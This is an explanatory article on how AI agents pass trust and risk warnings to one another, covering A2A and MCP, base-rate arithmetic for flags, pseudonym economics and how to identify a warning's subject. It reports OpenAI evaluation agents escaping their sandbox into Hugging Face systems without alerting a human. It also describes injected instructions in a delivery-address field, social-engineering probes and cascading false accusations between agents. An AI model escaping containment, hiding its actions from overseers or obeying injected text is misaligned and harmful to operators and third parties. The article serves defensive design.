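# Passing Trust and Risk Judgements Between AI Agents

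## What a shared risk judgement is and who is involved

An AI agent is a software system, driven by a language model, that uses tools and exchanges messages on someone's behalf. Its caller is the person or agent that sends it a request. A risk judgement is an agent's conclusion that a particular agent or caller is likely to cause harm. If the agent doesn't share the judgement, it affects only what that agent does next. A warning is a risk judgement that one agent has sent to another. The sender is the reporter, the agent that receives the warning is the recipient, and the agent or caller it concerns is the subject. Some systems also keep a shared risk record, which is a store of risk judgements that several agents can read or write.

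A warning tells the recipient about something it has not observed itself. This makes the warning useful but also risky, because the recipient usually cannot repeat the observation, and the program that reported it may have been mistaken.

### A suspicious caller

For example, a company that sells kitchen equipment online might run three agents. The support agent answers customers and can look up their accounts. The refunds agent pays money back. The data-export agent produces copies of account records for people entitled to them. One of the company's suppliers runs a fourth, the ordering agent, which accepts restocking orders and answers questions about delivery dates.

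A caller signs in to an existing account and asks the support agent to send a refund to a bank account that the company has never paid before. When the agent asks for the delivery address, the caller gives a wrong one, then the right one, and then asks how to get the full order history. A customer who has just moved house and changed banks could send these messages, but so could someone with a stolen password or a program working through a long list of stolen passwords. The support agent declines the refund and notes that the caller may be an impostor, but no other agent has this information yet.

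The company's three agents form a trust domain, a set of agents under one authority that accept the same identities and rules. The ordering agent belongs to the supplier's trust domain. The company can read the support agent's logs, correct its instructions or switch it off, but it can't do any of this to the ordering agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who governs the agents. In the simplest case, one organisation governs every agent. In a federated arrangement, several organisations deploy agents under rules they have agreed. In an open environment, there is no governing authority, and an agent may have almost no information about its counterpart. Gradient Institute points out that once agents belong to different organisations, no single organisation's controls reach all of them.

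### Identity, prediction and permission

In everyday speech, "trust" covers three separate things: proving who someone is, predicting how they will behave, and deciding what they may do. A system that confuses them will conclude more from a warning than it supports.

Authentication establishes that a party controls an identity. The suspicious caller passed this test by giving the right password. Agents use cryptographic keys instead of passwords. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, describes one such scheme in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). Each agent carries a signed badge that contains its description and names the organisation that issued the badge. Any other party can check the signature without having dealt with the agent before. AGNTCY adds that a valid badge shows only where the badge came from, and that trusting the issuer is "a separate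 policy call".

Trust and risk judgements are both predictions about behaviour. The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as the subjective probability that another party will perform a particular action, assessed before one can monitor it. A risk judgement is the same kind of prediction, but about harmful actions. A reputation score is also a prediction. It summarises many parties' past experience with a subject, usually as a number, like the percentage of positive ratings beside a marketplace seller's name. The score stays with an identity even when someone else takes over that identity. The account in the example may have eight years of clean orders, which would be part of the reason to steal it.

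Knowing an agent's identity also does not make its behaviour predictable. In 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which it gave its own agents a legitimate objective, solving a security benchmark. The agents still escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and, according to AGNTCY, reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for anything that would help them finish.

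Authorisation means deciding what a party may do, and it is separate from both authentication and risk judgement. The refunds agent might pay small sums to any authenticated customer, even a suspicious one, because the loss is bearable. The data-export agent might refuse a trustworthy stranger who has no right to the records. The 2025 enterprise guidance for A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, bases permission for each skill on the authenticated identity and advises granting only what the intended operation needs. It includes no step for a risk judgement, so a designer who wants one to affect permissions needs a written rule that applies it. Such a rule can take effect quickly. In AGNTCY's software, administrators list the tools an agent may invoke and mark those that need a person's approval. The software checks the list at each call, so if an administrator tightens it after a warning,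 the change applies to the next call, without waiting for the agent's credentials to expire.

### Four routes from one agent to another

The support agent could tell the refunds agent directly. A direct message is quick, the reporter chooses who receives it, and the recipient can ask questions. But the reporter has to know who needs it. The support agent may think of the refunds agent, because the caller wanted a refund, and overlook the data-export agent, which the caller will contact next.

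Writing to a shared record removes that difficulty. The support agent enters its suspicion once, and every agent that consults the record before acting will find it, including agents the company adds later. But the support agent no longer knows who will read the entry or why. An agent reading it three weeks later may mistake a note that meant "check this caller's identity before paying" for a finding of fraud.

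A central service also gathers judgements in one place, but agents send it a query about a subject and get back an answer, such as a score or a plain yes or no, instead of reading the judgements themselves. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* has an element of this design, in that trust scores from a separate component help determine which tool servers an agent may reach. The operator of a central service can combine reports by one consistent rule and keep the details private. But when the refunds agent receives the answer "high risk", it may be unable to find out whether five agents complained or one agent complained five times.

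Inheritance is the least visible route, because no agent has to send anything that looks like a warning. When one agent delegates a task to another, the second tends to adopt the first's assessment of whoever made the request. Suppose the support agent had only mild doubts about the caller and forwarded the refund request without mentioning them. The refunds agent would then see a request from a known member of its own trust domain and no sign of those doubts, so forwarding the request would in effect endorse the caller.

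Designers of agent protocols have begun to address delegation, mainly by working out how agents get permission. Under version 1.0 of A2A, an agent that reaches a step beyond its authority can pause the task and ask for authorisation. If the client that assigned the task is itself an agent working for someone else, it can pause its own task too and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person who can decide. AGNTCY has sketched a credential that might be passed back down. It would name the user, the agents in the chain, the one permitted action, the task and an expiry time. No such credential is in use yet, and the sketch has no field for an agent in the chain to record misgivings.

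### Where the question came from

The problem is older than language models. Around 2000, online marketplaces such as eBay published earlier buyers' reports to persuade people to send money to sellers they had never met. File-sharing networks faced a harder version of the problem, because a stranger's computer might offer a corrupted file and there was no company in the middle to complain to. EigenTrust, a method from 2003, computed a score for each computer from its peers' ratings.

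Researchers on multi-agent systems, the study of how autonomous programs cooperate and compete, took up the same question. Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis had already treated trust as something a program could compute. Later researchers distinguished direct experience from the reports of others, which they called witness information. Witness information is usually more plentiful but harder to use, because a witness can withhold or distort it. Researchers also disagreed about whether trust can pass between agents at all, since a bare value such as "0.3" means little to a recipient with different standards and stakes. The pragmatic reply was that a judgement with its qualifications attached is worth passing on whenever it helps the recipient decide better, which remains a reasonable test for any scheme of shared warnings.

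Passing trust and risk judgements between agents was long a mostly academic matter, because few agents dealt with strangers. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) traces three decades of attempts to build a web of cooperating agents and concludes that the main bottleneck was the agents' lack of general-purpose reasoning, not the network between them. Language models eased this limitation, and companies then needed common ways to connect the new agents. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents find and instruct one another.

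### What A2A and MCP settle, and what they leave open

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, the protocol standardises four objects. An Agent Card is a machine-readable description of an agent's identity, abilities and address, and of how to authenticate to it. A task is a unit of work with its own identifier and state. Messages carry the conversation about the task, and an artifact is what the task produces. Agents use these objects to cooperate without access to each other's memory, tools or internal state, a principle the A2A specification calls opaque execution.

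That principle makes sense between companies that do not want to expose their systems. It also means that the support agent's suspicion is not shared with other agents unless someone arranges for it to be. AGNTCY lists the fields of an A2A message as several identifiers, the sender's role, the content, references to other tasks, and room for metadata and extensions. None of these fields is for an assessment of a third party. A designer could put a warning in the free text or define an extension to hold it, but under A2A's guide, implementers should treat extension data from an outside party as untrusted input, so the recipient would still have to decide whether to believe the reporter.

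Signatures on Agent Cards solve the narrower problem of detecting altered cards. For example, an attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that work meant for the real agent goes to the attacker. A signature exposes that change, but a dishonest supplier can sign its own card correctly, so a valid signature does not show that the signer is a good choice for the work. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) therefore advises builders to verify the signature first and then decide separately whether to delegate to the organisation behind the key. A2A also has no standard registry of agents, so each deployment has to find or build its own catalogue of agents to deal with.

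MCP leaves a similar gap for tools. A host is the application that contains the language model, a server offers tools or data, and a client inside the host connects the two. A server can attach labels to its tools, such as one marking a tool as read-only. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), these descriptions are untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The people who deploy the client decide how to tell which servers are trusted.

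During the original review of these labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it knew it could not trust. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the contributors compromised by treating every label as a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it based on what it knows about the server. In practice, most clients know very little about the server and treat every server the user has installed as equally trusted. Contributors have since proposed more labels, including one for trust itself, to which Spahr-Summers's question would also apply.

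The July 2026 revision tightened a different part of the protocol, authorisation. A client must now check which authority sent an authorisation response, if the response names one, and must keep each credential tied to the authority that issued it. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements and stresses that none introduces a new concept of authorisation. They make it harder to misuse a credential from one setting in another, but a server with valid credentials can still label a tool read-only and use it to delete files.

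### A warning that never arrives, and a false one that reaches everyone

Suppose the caller really is an impostor. After the support agent turns them away, the caller opens a new conversation with the data-export agent, signs in with the same stolen password and asks for the order history. The data-export agent checks the password, finds that account holders may have their own records, and sends them. Every component has followed its specification. A2A also limits what the data-export agent could have found out, because a list of another agent's tasks includes only those the requester has permission to see. The company may not learn of the loss for months, because it sees nothing unusual when a warning fails to arrive.

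Now suppose the caller is the genuine customer, who has moved house. The support agent writes "suspected account takeover" into a record that all the company's agents read, and the company forwards its warnings to the supplier. The refunds agent refuses to pay, the data-export agent refuses to release the records, and the ordering agent holds back a replacement part. This is a false positive, a harmless subject judged to be dangerous, and sharing has spread the support agent's mistake to three other agents. If each agent also logs its refusal in the record, the next reader sees what looks like agreement among four observers, although only the support agent observed the caller.

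Gradient Institute describes a public experiment that went wrong in much this way, though the false belief was about a file, not a person. Several agents shared a file system. One of them referred to a contact list that didn't exist and asked another to use it, and the second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The remaining agents took the empty file as evidence that a real list had existed and had recently been corrupted, and all tried to recover it. They kept looking even though people repeatedly told them there had never been a list. This is a single case, and nobody was trying to deceive, but the agents mistook a by-product of the error for independent proof that the list had existed.

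Reducing the risk of one of these failures can increase the risk of the other. If the support agent reports every faint suspicion to every agent it can reach, the impostor is less likely to get the order history, but the customer who has moved house is more likely to be refused by all of them.

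## Deciding whether to pass a risk judgement on

Refusing a suspicious caller deals with the current request, but the support agent still has to decide whether to warn anyone else. A warning helps only if the caller is malicious, goes on to another agent, and would have got something from that agent without the warning. If the caller is harmless, the warning causes needless refusals. So a designer has to estimate how often a flag (a mark that a caller is suspicious) is right, and how the harm a warning would prevent compares with the harm from mistaken refusals.

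### What a local refusal leaves open

A malicious caller loses very little when an agent refuses a request. The impostor at the kitchen-equipment company moved on to the data-export agent, and a caller can also learn from a refusal which wording looks suspicious. If every agent acts only on its own judgement, an impostor can get the order history by persuading the most trusting agent that can release it.

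A caller can also split a harmful job into requests so small that no agent has reason to refuse any of them. Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026) studied one version in *SwarmReconGuard*, in which many identities each send a few valid requests to a service and together work out what it contains. The researchers built an artificial city-government service that revealed small facts, such as whether a ticket number existed and how many permits began with a given pair of characters. Their detectors received the traffic arriving at the service but no information about which identities were working together.

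Each identity sent only three requests. The researchers tested populations of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 identities with four kinds of harmless traffic and seven kinds of attack. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 440 runs and 3,666,300 requests. The harmless traffic included deliberately awkward cases, such as a legitimate bulk job that touched much of the service. The researchers fitted their detectors on two of the attacks and held back the other five. In one of those five, the identities spaced out their requests, and in another, attackers made up a fifth of an otherwise ordinary population.

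One detector compared each batch of traffic with statistical models of harmless and hostile behaviour. It caught every run of the two familiar attacks and raised no false alarms, but it caught only 3% of runs of the five unfamiliar ones. A second detector used a method called CUSUM to keep a running total of weak evidence. Suspicious batches increased the total and innocent-looking ones lowered it, though never below zero, and the detector raised an alarm when the total passed a threshold. It caught 75% of the familiar attack runs and 20.5% of the unfamiliar ones. A variant that accumulated a mixture of signals caught 85.7% of attack runs with 10,000 identities, 31.4% with 1,000, and none with 10 or 100.

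These results favour pooling, because three valid requests from one identity reveal almost nothing and the useful evidence lay in the combined traffic. They favour pooling observations more than risk judgements, because in a split attack no single agent sees enough to form a judgement. A rule to share suspicions would therefore produce no messages. The agents would have to send records of requests to a common monitor before any of them had concluded anything about the caller.

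The experiment supports even that conclusion only indirectly. Tavakkoli and colleagues used scripted identities, not language-model agents, and a single artificial service. Their detectors never blocked a request, no agents warned one another, and the researchers did not compare a detector that saw all the traffic with several that each saw part of it.

Even with pooling, detection is limited by how much attack traffic differs from ordinary traffic. If attacks and harmless activity are equally common, a detector that sees only traffic can classify at most ½ × (1 + TV) of cases correctly, where TV (total variation distance) measures the difference between the two kinds of traffic, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If attackers reproduce ordinary traffic exactly, TV is 0 and even the best detector is right only half the time. Tavakkoli and colleagues therefore recommend combining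 detection with measures such as tighter authorisation and shorter answers that disclose less. An agent can adopt these measures on its own, without accusing anyone.

### How often a flag is right

The main argument for keeping a judgement local is that when malicious callers are rare, most of the callers flagged by even a fairly accurate detector can be harmless. Suppose one caller in 1,000 is malicious, and the support agent's detector catches 90% of malicious callers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 callers, the detector flags 90 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 8.3% of the 1,089 flagged callers are malicious.

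The flag still raises the probability that a caller is malicious from 0.1% to 8.3%. But harmless callers are so numerous that 1% of them far outnumber 90% of the malicious ones. The table gives the probability that a flagged caller is malicious under other assumptions, with the detector still catching 90% of malicious callers.

| Malicious callers | Detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless callers | Detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless callers |
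|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% |

Published accuracy figures can overstate how often a detector's alarms will be right in real use, because test sets usually contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Tavakkoli and colleagues tested their CUSUM detector on 280 attacks and 160 harmless runs. It caught 101 of the attacks and raised two false alarms, so 98.1% of its alarms were right. If only one run in 1,000 were an attack and the detector performed at the same rates, about 2.8% of its alarms would be right.

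A false flag does more harm once the support agent shares it, because the customer can no longer get around it by trying another agent, as happened to the customer who had moved house. The warning is also hard to take back. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, explains that agents can forward, summarise and amplify one another's messages and store them in shared memory, so a failure in one agent may become a failure of the whole system. The survey mainly covers malicious instructions, but an honest mistake can spread in the same ways.

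### A rule for choosing

Let p be the probability that the flagged caller is malicious. Let H be the harm that the warning would avoid if the caller is malicious, and C the cost of the wrongful refusals it would cause if the caller is harmless. Over many similar flags, sharing saves H in a fraction p of cases and costs C in the remaining fraction, 1 − p. The average gain from sharing is therefore p × H − (1 − p) × C, and the agent should share when that is positive:

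**share if p × H > (1 − p) × C**

Dividing both sides by p × C turns the rule into a ratio, so an agent should share the judgement if H / C is greater than (1 − p) / p. In the example, (1 − p) / p is 999 / 90, or about 11. The harm avoided by stopping one impostor must be more than about 11 times the cost of wrongly refusing one customer, because the flagged callers include about 11 harmless customers for every impostor.

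Suppose the data-export agent is the only agent that can release the order history, a stolen history costs $2,000 to fix, and wrongly refusing a genuine customer costs $50 in staff time and lost goodwill. Warning the data-export agent avoids an average of $165 in harm per flag and costs an average of $46, so the support agent should send the warning. If a stolen history cost only $500, the average harm avoided would drop to $41, which is less than the $46 cost, and the support agent should not send it.

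H is easy to overestimate because it covers only the harm that this warning prevents. It is smaller if the impostor is unlikely to approach the recipient, or if the recipient's own checks would probably have stopped the theft. If the data-export agent already demands a code from the customer's phone before it releases anything, a warning adds little, however valuable the records are. A company can easily underestimate C if it counts only its own losses, because much of C falls on customers, such as the afternoon a customer spent trying to recover a refund.

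The simplest way to estimate p is to have people investigate a random sample of flagged callers and measure what fraction are malicious. This doesn't require separate estimates of how common impostors are or how many the detector catches. A language model's statement that it is "90% sure" can replace this estimate only after someone has checked how often such statements are right. The estimate also needs revising as evidence arrives, but a second flag should raise it only if the second agent observed something itself rather than copying the first.

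The agent applies the same rule separately to decide whether to refuse the original request, using that decision's own H and C. The refund in the example would have sent money straight to an unknown bank account, so the support agent could reasonably refuse it at a probability of 8.3% and still decide that the evidence was too weak to justify a warning. A system that automatically turns every refusal into a warning treats these two decisions as one.

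### More recipients and milder responses

Adding recipients doesn't always change whether the support agent should pass the judgement on. If each recipient guards something different and an impostor would go after all of it, each extra warning increases both the harm avoided and the number of wrongful refusals. The agent can then apply the rule to each recipient separately.

More often, several agents guard the same thing. Suppose the company now has ten other agents, and three of them can release the order history. An impostor needs only one copy, so the harm at stake is still $2,000. Assume that a genuine customer would contact every agent and lose $50 at each refusal. Warning the three agents avoids an average of $165 in harm per flag and costs $138, so it is barely worthwhile. Warning all ten costs $459 but still avoids only $165, because the other seven have nothing for the impostor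 to steal. Warning two of the three may be the worst choice, since a persistent impostor will find the third and the two warned agents will still refuse genuine customers.

So the support agent should warn every agent that could cause the harm and no others, and send no warning if even that group is larger than the rule allows. The assumption that a genuine customer visits every agent overstates how much warnings harm genuine customers, since most want one thing and contact one or two agents. But being refused by every agent may be worse than the separate refusals added together, because the customer may lose access to their money rather than just some time.

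The cost also depends on what recipients do with the warning. Suppose the three agents each respond by asking for more proof, such as a code sent to a phone number already on file. Each check costs a genuine customer about $2 in time and trouble and stops 80% of impostors. The warning then avoids $1,600 of harm when the caller is malicious, or an average of $132 per flag. The average cost per flag falls from $138 to less than $6. The warning would be worth sending even if only one flagged caller in 270 were malicious, compared with one in 14 if the agents refused outright.

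Even a careless warning to all ten agents would cost only $18 on average if they all asked for proof. A milder response therefore spares genuine customers a refusal and also lets agents share weaker evidence with more recipients. But the saving depends on what the recipients do, which the reporter may not control. If the support agent expects recipients to ask for proof but half of them refuse the customer outright, it should use the cost of those refusals in the rule.

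### Useful warnings in two live studies

In two studies from 2026, language-model agents exchanged warnings without anyone telling them to. In the first, *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let six agents act fairly freely in a laboratory for two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, long-term memory and messaging. Each had its own virtual machine and email account, and could run commands and rewrite its own operating instructions. The agents talked to people and to one another on Discord, a chat service. Each agent had an owner with authority over it. Twenty AI researchers, most of whom had no such authority, tried to make the agents misbehave.

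Most of the published cases describe failures, but case 16 describes an attack that two agents stopped by sharing information. The agents, Doug and Mira, both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and belonged to a researcher called Andy. Another researcher, Natalie, separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Andy then sent a routine reminder to check emails and handle replies, and both agents posted summaries of their recent activity in their shared channel.

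Doug recognised the request from Mira's summary. It warned Mira that Natalie was taking both of them through the same steps, starting with an ordinary conversation about research, then asking them to list the files on the machine, and then asking them to move some of the files and show the result. Doug called this social engineering, which means manipulating someone into giving up access or information. Mira said it had trusted the research conversation, asked Andy how cautious to be, and promised to stop carrying out Natalie's file requests.

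Doug's local refusal did nothing to protect Mira, and the warning arrived only after Mira had complied. The warning was still useful because Doug described what Natalie had asked for and in what order, so Mira could compare the account with its own messages. Mira then decided to refuse only one kind of request from one person, who had no particular right to have files moved on someone else's machine. A mistaken warning would therefore have done little harm, so the sharing rule would favour a warning even at a fairly low probability of malice.

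But the "threat" was a researcher doing what the study had invited her to do. Doug correctly recognised a probe, yet nobody meant any harm, so the case can't show that the warning prevented any. It is a single episode, with no comparison pair of agents that lacked a shared channel, and it records what Mira committed to doing, not how Mira handled a later request. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find vulnerabilities, not to estimate how often agents fail. After the two weeks, they used the same habit of sharing to spread a false accusation.

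The second study, Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), was much larger. It describes attacks that researchers staged on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class systems, and a timer activated them every few minutes. They could post in a public forum, send private messages, schedule meetings, and trade goods in a marketplace. They also voted on one another's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. By the time of the tests, the agents had weeks of conversation history and established reputations.

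A few of the agents became cautious without specific instructions. One began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content on the platform, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its user's private data. Another drew on the discussion the attacks had provoked to write a privacy manifesto, which became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later refused attacks that had worked before, echoing the manifesto's language. According to Microsoft Research, new agents picked up the same norms before facing any attack.

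The echoed language is some evidence that the manifesto influenced the refusals, since agents that had become cautious for unrelated reasons would be less likely to use its phrases. The size of that influence is unknown, because Microsoft Research gives no refusal rates from before and after the manifesto and had no comparison group of agents that never saw it. It also doesn't count the harmless requests that the newly cautious agents turned away, so the study gives no estimate of H or C. The same forum also carried a false accusation against an agent.

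The cautions that spread on Microsoft's platform were mostly about kinds of request, not particular callers. A general caution doesn't lead every agent to refuse the same customer, but it can make them all a little more suspicious of anyone who makes a similar request. If many harmless callers make such requests, the total harm can still be large.

Agents do not always volunteer a warning, even when they have plenty to report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to Platformer, the search found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a human and none that did so.

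## Saying whom the warning is about and what it rests on

When the support agent warns the data-export agent about a caller, it has to identify the caller by something the data-export agent can check when a request arrives, such as a session, an account or a network address. A description like "the suspicious caller" isn't enough, because the data-export agent has never met the caller. Each identifier covers a different group of people, so the choice determines which harmless people the warning affects and how easily the impostor can evade it.

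### Seven things a warning can name

The narrowest choice is the session, a single signed-in conversation. A warning about a session affects almost nobody else, but the impostor can escape it by signing in again. A warning about the account would still apply after the new sign-in, but if the account was stolen, the data-export agent would refuse its rightful owner as well as the thief.

If the caller is itself an agent, a warning could also be about its type, model, version, provider or instance (one running copy). *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes a separate entry for each of these in the identity tokens that agents present, which are signed statements of who is calling.

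| What the warning names | Who else it affects | How the subject escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Almost nobody | Signs in again |
| Account | The rightful owner, if the account is stolen | Opens or steals another account |
| Cryptographic key | Anyone who shares the key, or its owner if it is stolen | Creates a new key |
| Agent instance | Other people who use that instance | Has its owner start another copy |
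| Owner | All the owner's harmless agents | Has to register or borrow another legal identity |
| Underlying model | Every other agent that runs on the model | Switches to another model |
| Network address | Everyone who shares the address | Moves to another address |

A key is a particularly poor way to identify the subject of a warning, because well-run systems replace keys often. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends short-lived credentials for agents and describes the SPIFFE identity system, which issues a new key with each credential. A warning that names a key therefore stops working at the next routine replacement, even if the agent does nothing to avoid it. The paper also requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same while its keys change. A warning should name that identifier, and the recipient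 can use the current key to check which agent holds it.

Naming the model makes sense when the warning is about a fault in the model rather than an agent's misconduct. If an agent leaked data because its model obeyed instructions hidden in a web page, other agents on the same model may have the same weakness, and their owners would want to know. But a recipient that treats the warning as an accusation will refuse thousands of agents that have done nothing wrong.

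### Free new names make newcomers suspect

A subject with a bad record can drop its identity and return under a new one, which is known as whitewashing. Recipients can't tell the returning offender from a genuine newcomer, so they have a reason to distrust both. Friedman and Resnick worked out how much of this distrust a system can avoid in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999; journal version 2001).

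In their model, many players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round a fixed fraction of the players, α, leaves for good and newcomers take their places. Everyone can see each name's history of play, but a player can take a new name for free.

If players had to keep their names, a mild rule would be enough. Everyone would cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, and punish only players who had broken the rule in the previous round. This rule fails if players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2, and return as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. The players could instead threaten to stop cooperating permanently if anyone cheats. But in a large population, somebody cheats by accident or out of malice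 almost at once, and then nobody cooperates again.

What does survive mistakes is a convention that makes newcomers pay dues. Veterans with clean records cheat newcomers some of the time, and the newcomers cooperate anyway. This makes a new name expensive enough that a veteran gains nothing by cheating and starting again. Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large, mistakes are rare and α is below 0.3, no equilibrium (an arrangement that no player gains by departing from alone) does significantly better. The average gain per player in each round is

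**1 − α / (2 − α)**

compared with 1 for full cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each round, distrust of newcomers costs about 5% of the possible gains, and if a fifth leave, about 11%.

These percentages apply to a simple game and don't predict losses in a network of agents. The model also assumes the public history is accurate, which a shared risk record may not be. But the reasoning applies wherever names are free: if new agents get the same treatment as agents with long clean records, a bad record deters nobody. The loss also grows with turnover, and a company can create and discard agents much faster than people open marketplace accounts.

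A newcomer's dues can be milder than being cheated. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who shipped to established buyers immediately but waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear. The supplier's ordering agent could similarly ask an unfamiliar buyer's agent to pay in advance.

An entry fee for each new name would be simpler but works badly when players differ in wealth, because a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat keeps poor honest players out. Friedman and Resnick preferred what they called once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary checks a person's real identity and certifies only one name for them in each arena, meaning a set of activities that share reputations. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the name without seeing it, so the person stays anonymous. In the model, this restores full cooperation, apart from accidents, when everyone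 distrusts uncertified names.

An agent's certificate would have to be tied to the identity of a person or company, since an owner can replace anything that belongs to the agent itself. The intermediary would then need a policy on subsidiaries and shell companies. A person who borrows other people's identities can still get several certificates and use several names at once, known as Sybil identities. Friedman and Resnick asked whether the arena for one name should be eBay's Beanie Baby auctions, all of eBay, or every online auction. A larger arena makes people more accountable but gives them less anonymity.

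### One network address, many callers

A warning about a network address can count against people who had nothing to do with the behaviour that prompted it. CircleID's *IP Reputation for AI Teams* describes how this happens to agents. Many companies run their agents through cloud providers or proxy networks, where unrelated customers send traffic from the same range of addresses. If one customer's activity gets a range onto a blocklist, websites treat traffic from all of them as suspicious. An agent may then face more CAPTCHA tests (puzzles meant to stop automated programs) or more refusals. Some sites return incomplete data without any error, so the agent's owner may not notice for some time.

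The article's author works for IPXO, a company in the IP-address business, and recommends dedicated addresses. He gives no figures for how often this happens to innocent agents. But the mechanism is straightforward, because a site that checks only the address cannot distinguish the customers who share it.

By the sharing rule from the previous section, naming a shared address in a warning can cost far more than it saves. Suppose agents from 500 companies use one address, and the reporter knows for certain that one of them is malicious. Each agent makes one request to a recipient that refuses the whole address. Using the earlier figures, the refusals avoid $2,000 of harm but cost the 499 harmless companies $50 each, or $24,950 in total, so even certainty about the culprit doesn't justify naming the address. If the recipient instead asked every caller for further proof, at $2 each and with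 an 80% chance of stopping the malicious one, the warning would avoid $1,600 of harm at a cost of $998.

The culprit can move to another address. The CircleID author argues that frequent changes look automated and so attract suspicion, but this doesn't help the customers still using the old address. An address is therefore more useful as supporting evidence than as the subject of a warning, unless the recipient knows that only one party uses it.

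### Copies, updates and sales

An agent can also change while its name stays the same, or keep its behaviour under a new name. Whether an old warning should still apply depends on what caused the behaviour the warning describes. If the cause was the agent's written instructions, every copy with those instructions is likely to behave the same way, and the warning should cover them all. If an attacker planted false information in one instance's memory, the warning should cover only that instance and any copies made from it afterwards.

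*Real-Time Risk Signals for AI Agent Authorization* (Gupta, 2026) proposes that when an agent starts other agents to help it, these helpers automatically inherit their parent's risk score. The paper's sample policy refuses a helper's requests once the parent's score reaches 50 out of 100. This prevents a compromised agent from continuing its work through its helpers, but a false positive about the parent also stops every helper, including those doing harmless jobs.

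When an agent's model is updated, a reasonable compromise is to keep the agent's identifier and record the model version in every warning. Recipients can then give less weight to evidence about an earlier version, whether good or bad, until they have seen how the new one behaves. If an update erased the agent's record, an owner could escape a bad reputation by updating the model. If the whole record carried over unchanged, an agent would remain under suspicion for a fault its owner had fixed, and it could also keep a good reputation that a different model had earned.

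When an owner sells an agent, its old name may disappear without anyone intending it. A SPIFFE identifier contains the name of the trust domain, so a buyer that moves the agent into its own domain gives it a new identifier, and warnings about the old one no longer match. In other sales, the buyer keeps the agent's name. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Steven Tadelis in which skilled players sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative, though not worthless.

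A sale changes who controls the agent but may leave its instructions and model unchanged. Warnings about the seller's dishonesty should therefore stay with the seller, and warnings about the agent's instructions should follow the agent. The buyer should have to earn a good reputation again. These rules are deductions from the incentives, and nobody has yet shown that they work in practice.

### Verdict, number, account or evidence

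After naming the subject, the support agent has to decide how much to say. It could send a bare verdict such as "high risk", a number, a written account, or the evidence itself.

| Content | Use to the recipient | Privacy | Room for error | Exposure to hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Quick to apply, but gives no reason | Reveals least | The recipient can't spot a mistake | Very low, if software accepts only listed values |
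| Number | Allows different responses at different levels | Reveals little | The two agents may use different scales | Very low, if software accepts only numbers |
| Written account | Explains what happened | May include personal details | The summary may omit or exaggerate | High |
| Evidence | Lets the recipient check the claim | Reveals most | The recipient can catch the reporter's mistakes but may misread the material | High |

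Hidden instructions are text that a language model mistakes for a command. Suppose the impostor writes in the delivery-address field that this customer has passed all checks and that agents should release the order history. If the support agent quotes that sentence in its warning, it delivers the impostor's message to the agent the impostor wants to influence. Raw evidence carries the same danger, because chat logs consist largely of what the caller typed.

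Numbers avoid this problem but are easy to misunderstand. Gupta's example concerns an agent that normally reads 15 invoices a minute and then reads 847 in 12 seconds, about 280 times its usual rate. Its risk score rises to 45 and then, after it retries a refused request, to 65. In Gupta's narrative the system cuts the agent off at 60, but his sample code does so only at 80, so an agent scoring 65 would be locked out under the first threshold but not the second.

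A recipient also needs to know how carefully someone checked a claim. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a record for each piece of evidence about an agent. The record lists the agent, the task, the checking method and its strength, the outcome, the time, and any later dispute or reversal. An expert's attempt to break the work ranks above an automated test, which ranks above a scan of the code. The paper also proposes separate records for each kind of task, so that 500 successful debugging jobs don't make an agent look like a good security auditor. It does not test the proposal in an experiment.

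The design by Chishti and colleagues also suggests a way to provide evidence without sending it to everyone. The full evidence stays in ordinary storage, and the shared record holds only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the evidence. Anyone allowed to open the evidence can recompute the fingerprint to check whether anyone has altered it. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is harder when nobody outside the company may see the evidence, because techniques that prove a claim without revealing the data are slow or weaken the proof.

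### A minimal warning about the caller

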